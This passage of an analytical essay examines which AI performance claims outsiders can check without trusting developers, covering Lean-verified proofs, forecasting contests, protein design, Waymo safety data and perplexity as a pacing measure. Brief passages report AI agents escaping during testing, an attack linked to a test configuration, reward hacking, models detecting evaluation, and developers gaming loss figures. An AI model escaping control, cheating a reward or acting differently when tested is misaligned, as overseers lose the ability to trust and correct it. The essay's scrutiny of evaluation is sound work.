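The Hugging Face attack came from a configuration that OpenAI was testing and customers did not use. The EU AI Act excludes much of this testing because it takes place before the product reaches the market. California's general laws have no such exclusion, and because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, a court there can enforce an order directly. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block the suit, since it preserves general laws, but OpenAI could argue that an order on how it tests models amounts to a state safety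 rule for developers.

Other states base their claims on harm to their own residents. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June under its consumer protection law and other theories, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Boone counts at least eight states that have sued over ChatGPT, alleging that it harms children and gives dangerous advice. OpenAI could meet many such orders by changing the deployed configuration in one state, for example by adding stricter age checks and safeguards for users in Florida. But it can't test a model carefully for Californians alone, so an order about testing would protect people in every state and country where OpenAI offers that model.

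## Performance that can be checked without an authority

Outsiders can check a proof written by an OpenAI model without seeing the company's logs, and whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on who writes the tests, holds the weights or owns the chips. By contrast, they can't settle California's dispute with OpenAI over how many times the company's agents escaped, because OpenAI keeps the logs.

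A result lies outside the contest over power to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Someone other than the system's maker stated the task, preferably before the system existed.
2. Anyone competent can check the answer cheaply.
3. Checkers with opposed interests reach the same verdict.

A developer that sets its own test can choose one that suits its model. If a check costs $10 million, only a few organisations can run it, and everyone else has to trust them. Opponents also need to be able to agree on the result, because some answers are quick to read but hard to judge. A company's employee and its competitor will get the same total from a column of figures, but they may disagree about whether an essay is good.

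### Proofs and counterexamples

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another, such as (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*). A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a constant other than zero, some polynomial rule undoes the original one. In this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes the rule.

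In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The map's Jacobian determinant is constant, yet the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. A sceptic can check this by computing one determinant and substituting two points. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

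The proofs that VP ≠ VNP, from November 2026, are much longer. The problem, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1979, compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant is quick to compute, while the work for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method. For a table with 50 rows, that is roughly 10^5 steps against 10^16 or more. Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications would close this gap.

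On 23 November, Anthropic published a 70-page paper with a proof by Claude that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes an accompanying version in Lean, with 324 files and about 73,000 lines. In this programming language, an author writes out every definition and step, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, also with a Lean version. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. Each company had a reason to look for errors in the other's proof, and anyone with a computer can run the Lean check.

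The design firm ZURB contrasts an earlier batch of OpenAI's Lean proofs, from August 2026, with the company's October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from Paul Erdős's list. The 2025 claim proved false within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of those problems, looked into it. ZURB credits Lean with the difference, which is only partly right. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, and it took someone who knew the literature to expose the mistake. A Lean check would not have caught it, because the mathematics was not the problem.

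### Forecasts, speed and price

In a forecasting contest, who was right depends on what happens. Forecasters give their probabilities beforehand, so no model can have trained on the answer. On the scale the forecasting site Metaculus normally uses, a forecaster who gave 80% to something that then happened beats one who gave 65% by 100 × ln(0.80/0.65), or about 21 points.

In spring 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. By summer 2026, the lead had fallen to 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, December 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On the same scale, 0.26 points is the difference between forecasts of 80% and 79.8%. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

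Forecasts are a little less independent of an authority than proofs are. One question shows almost nothing about a forecaster's skill, since an event with a 30% chance still happens three times in ten. A contest therefore needs many questions, and somebody has to choose them. Somebody also has to decide unclear outcomes, such as whether a partial truce counts as a ceasefire. But the bots and the professionals answer the same questions, and an odd ruling is about as likely to hurt one side as the other.

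Any customer can measure a model's speed and check its price on a bill, but deciding what to compare is harder. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens on a task, while another costs $10 per million but uses only 6,000. The task costs 10 cents with the first model and 6 cents with the second, so the model with the lower list price is more expensive here. The order could reverse on a different task, so customers can agree on every bill and still disagree about which model is cheaper.

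### Proteins and car crashes

Whether a protein binds to its target doesn't depend on what its designer hoped, but finding out requires a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reports evidence of binding across five targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the count as 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, and compares it with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model.

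With 322 designs tested, the true success rate behind the measured 10.9% could be anywhere between about 7.5% and 14%, so luck doesn't explain the gap. The choice of targets might explain it, because some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Laboratories also have to decide how strong a signal counts as binding. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and picked the candidates to test, so the 10.9% reflects their work as well as GPT-6.2's. In a second experiment, the models redesigned parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. The redesigns started from natural molecules or ones that others had already designed, so the higher rate doesn't mean the models had improved.

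OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava on the laboratory tests. OpenAI chose the experiments but couldn't control whether the proteins would bind. A competitor with the sequences could order the same proteins and repeat the experiment. This costs far more than running Lean, but many universities could afford it. The designs therefore meet each of the three conditions in part.

Waymo's safety record is also based on real events, in this case crashes, which are hard to hide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. However, Waymo decided which human drivers were comparable.

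Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over that distance. An 82% reduction means Waymo's cars had 180. If the fairer human figure were 500, perhaps because human drivers spend more time on dangerous roads, the reduction would be 64%. A critic can reasonably dispute the 82%, but the human figure would have to be more than five times too high for the cars to be no safer than people by this measure.

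Injury rates, however, leave out incidents in which no one is hurt. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo said no one was hurt.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Proofs and crashes measure particular abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a neutral measure of general ability that developers could use when they agree on safety limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki would measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning.

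Suppose a model reads a text of four tokens and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01. Perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*), where *P* is the product and *N* is the number of tokens, so here it is 0.01^(−1/4), or 3.16. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 has a product of 0.04 and a perplexity of 2.24. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

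A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. If the model gives a text the probability *P*, it can be used to store that text in about −log₂ *P* bits, so the first model needs 6.6 bits for the four tokens and the second needs 4.6. Pachocki thinks most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better compressors, and that other techniques mainly harness it.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

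He prefers this measure for several good reasons. One number covers many abilities, and it keeps falling after models reach the top of ordinary benchmarks. It might warn of an ability no one has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping is easier.

Someone still has to choose the text on which a model's loss is measured. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own codebase, which competitors can't see. A model that predicts that code well may be worse at predicting other text, such as Portuguese newspapers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes that OpenAI also admits it kept only a small amount of text out of training for this purpose.

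Even on the same text, a model's loss per token depends on how it splits the text into tokens. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total log probability, −100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but developers would first have to agree to do it. Anthropic answered OpenAI by publishing its own loss curve, measured on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

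Outsiders can do better with open-weight models, because they can run the same text through all of them. Ivanov did this for reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and compared the results with Epoch AI's overall index of capabilities. Among models with the same perplexity, index scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or mixed training data. The choice of text may therefore matter less than it seems for following a trend, though Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

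Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomes the data but objects to using it as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, names three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and he shows this with OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's data | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
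| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The scores come from Anthropic, which tests Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations. Comparing the companies on these scores would be unfair, but Kaplan compares OpenAI's models only with one another.

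He also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could raise it by changing the end of pre-training and still get a strong product after reinforcement learning. But to score worse on an index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a weaker model or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a new way of splitting text into tokens was a trick or an improvement.

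Kaplan's last objection is about safety. If developers can't improve the first stage, they will rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran automated tests on four Claude models with similar later training. The models with a stronger first stage behaved better, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this evidence preliminary because the largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

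Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, as one measure among several. They think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the developers, but note that Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate. For closed models, the third party would also need access to the probabilities behind each answer. So although perplexity is simple to calculate, only the developers can do it for now. Kaplan prefers a mix of ability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research, which would leave even more choices to whoever runs the evaluation.

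### Where power returns

Valiant set his problem 47 years before Claude solved it, so no AI company can have designed it to make a model look good. But companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to announce. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof. The proofs would be equally valid however many problems the model had tried, but its success rate would be about 83% if it had tried 12 and 2% if it had tried 500.

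*OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that the tokens for those ten results cost about $2,000. A university department could pay that, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the model. Other results would be too expensive for a department even if it had access to the model. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, at a cost in the millions of dollars.

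OpenAI also decided when anyone could check the result, which it described on a press call before publishing the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had meanwhile posted work on closely related problems, with Lean proofs that anyone could run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published proof supported a narrower claim than the one OpenAI had announced, which people who had heard only the press call couldn't have known.

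People can also misunderstand what a theorem proved in Lean means. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one in the paper, with the same definitions and assumptions. For example, Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP theorem covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. Summarizing it as "the permanent is hard in every number system" would be wrong, even though the Lean proof is right. In some fields, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant, which is easy to compute. The theorem still holds in those fields, but for a different polynomial.

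A mathematician can guard against this by reading the definitions and the final statement, which is much less work than reading 73,000 lines. Checking who deserves credit is harder, and Lean doesn't do it. Vidmar reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's August proofs.

A proof doesn't show how the model found it. Anthropic says an internal version of Claude discovered the VP ≠ VNP proof and wrote the paper, with researchers helping to improve the presentation. Outsiders can check the proof, but they would have to run the model again to find out how much help it had or how often it would succeed on a similar problem, and they need Anthropic's permission to do that. An embedded evaluator could watch another run on problems that outsiders had chosen.

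### What nobody has measured

Some aspects of performance are undisputed only because nobody has made a claim about them, rather than because rivals have checked them, as with a theorem. How well a model drafts letters in a particular insurance office is probably an example. No benchmark covers it, and the supplier may never have promised anything about it. The first person to publish a figure for the office will decide what counts as a good letter, and the supplier, the manager and the staff may all want different standards.

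AI has probably improved fastest on tasks that a computer can mark, because developers can most easily use reinforcement learning on them. If so, the results that are easiest to trust come from the fields where AI is strongest, such as mathematics, and are a poor guide to how well it does tasks a computer can't mark, such as writing a letter to a grieving customer.

AI also saves less time on tasks that are hard to check. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write, and one AI draft in ten is so poor that the employee has to start again. If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, the average report takes 15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes because the employee has to reread all the sources, the average report takes 56 minutes, even though the drafts are equally good. This fits the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan,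 2026) that changes in people and organisations, more than gains in capability, will set the pace at which AI transforms society.

Jake Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that anyone can verify OpenAI's mathematical proofs in minutes, but that checking lags behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Taylor, who helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST and now runs Axiomatic AI, wants the government to help close this gap. He asks CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic media. Federal agencies would then require suppliers to show which constraints they had checked, by what method and with how much uncertainty. He also wants published evaluations to state how much remains unmeasured.

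The usual objection to public tests is that they show an adversary what to evade. Taylor answers that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust the standards because NIST developed them in the open. The comparison is only half right, because a public encryption algorithm is safe only when each user has a secret key. Nothing similar protects a public set of questions, so developers can train on it. CAISI could avoid this problem by publishing only its methods and retired questions.

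Public tests still won't cover the insurance office's own work. The office could run its own trial by assigning 400 letters at random, half to employees with the model and half to employees without it, and recording the time, errors and complaints. It would have to write down what counts as an error before the trial begins, so that the supplier can't choose the comparison afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which letters involved the model should check them for errors.
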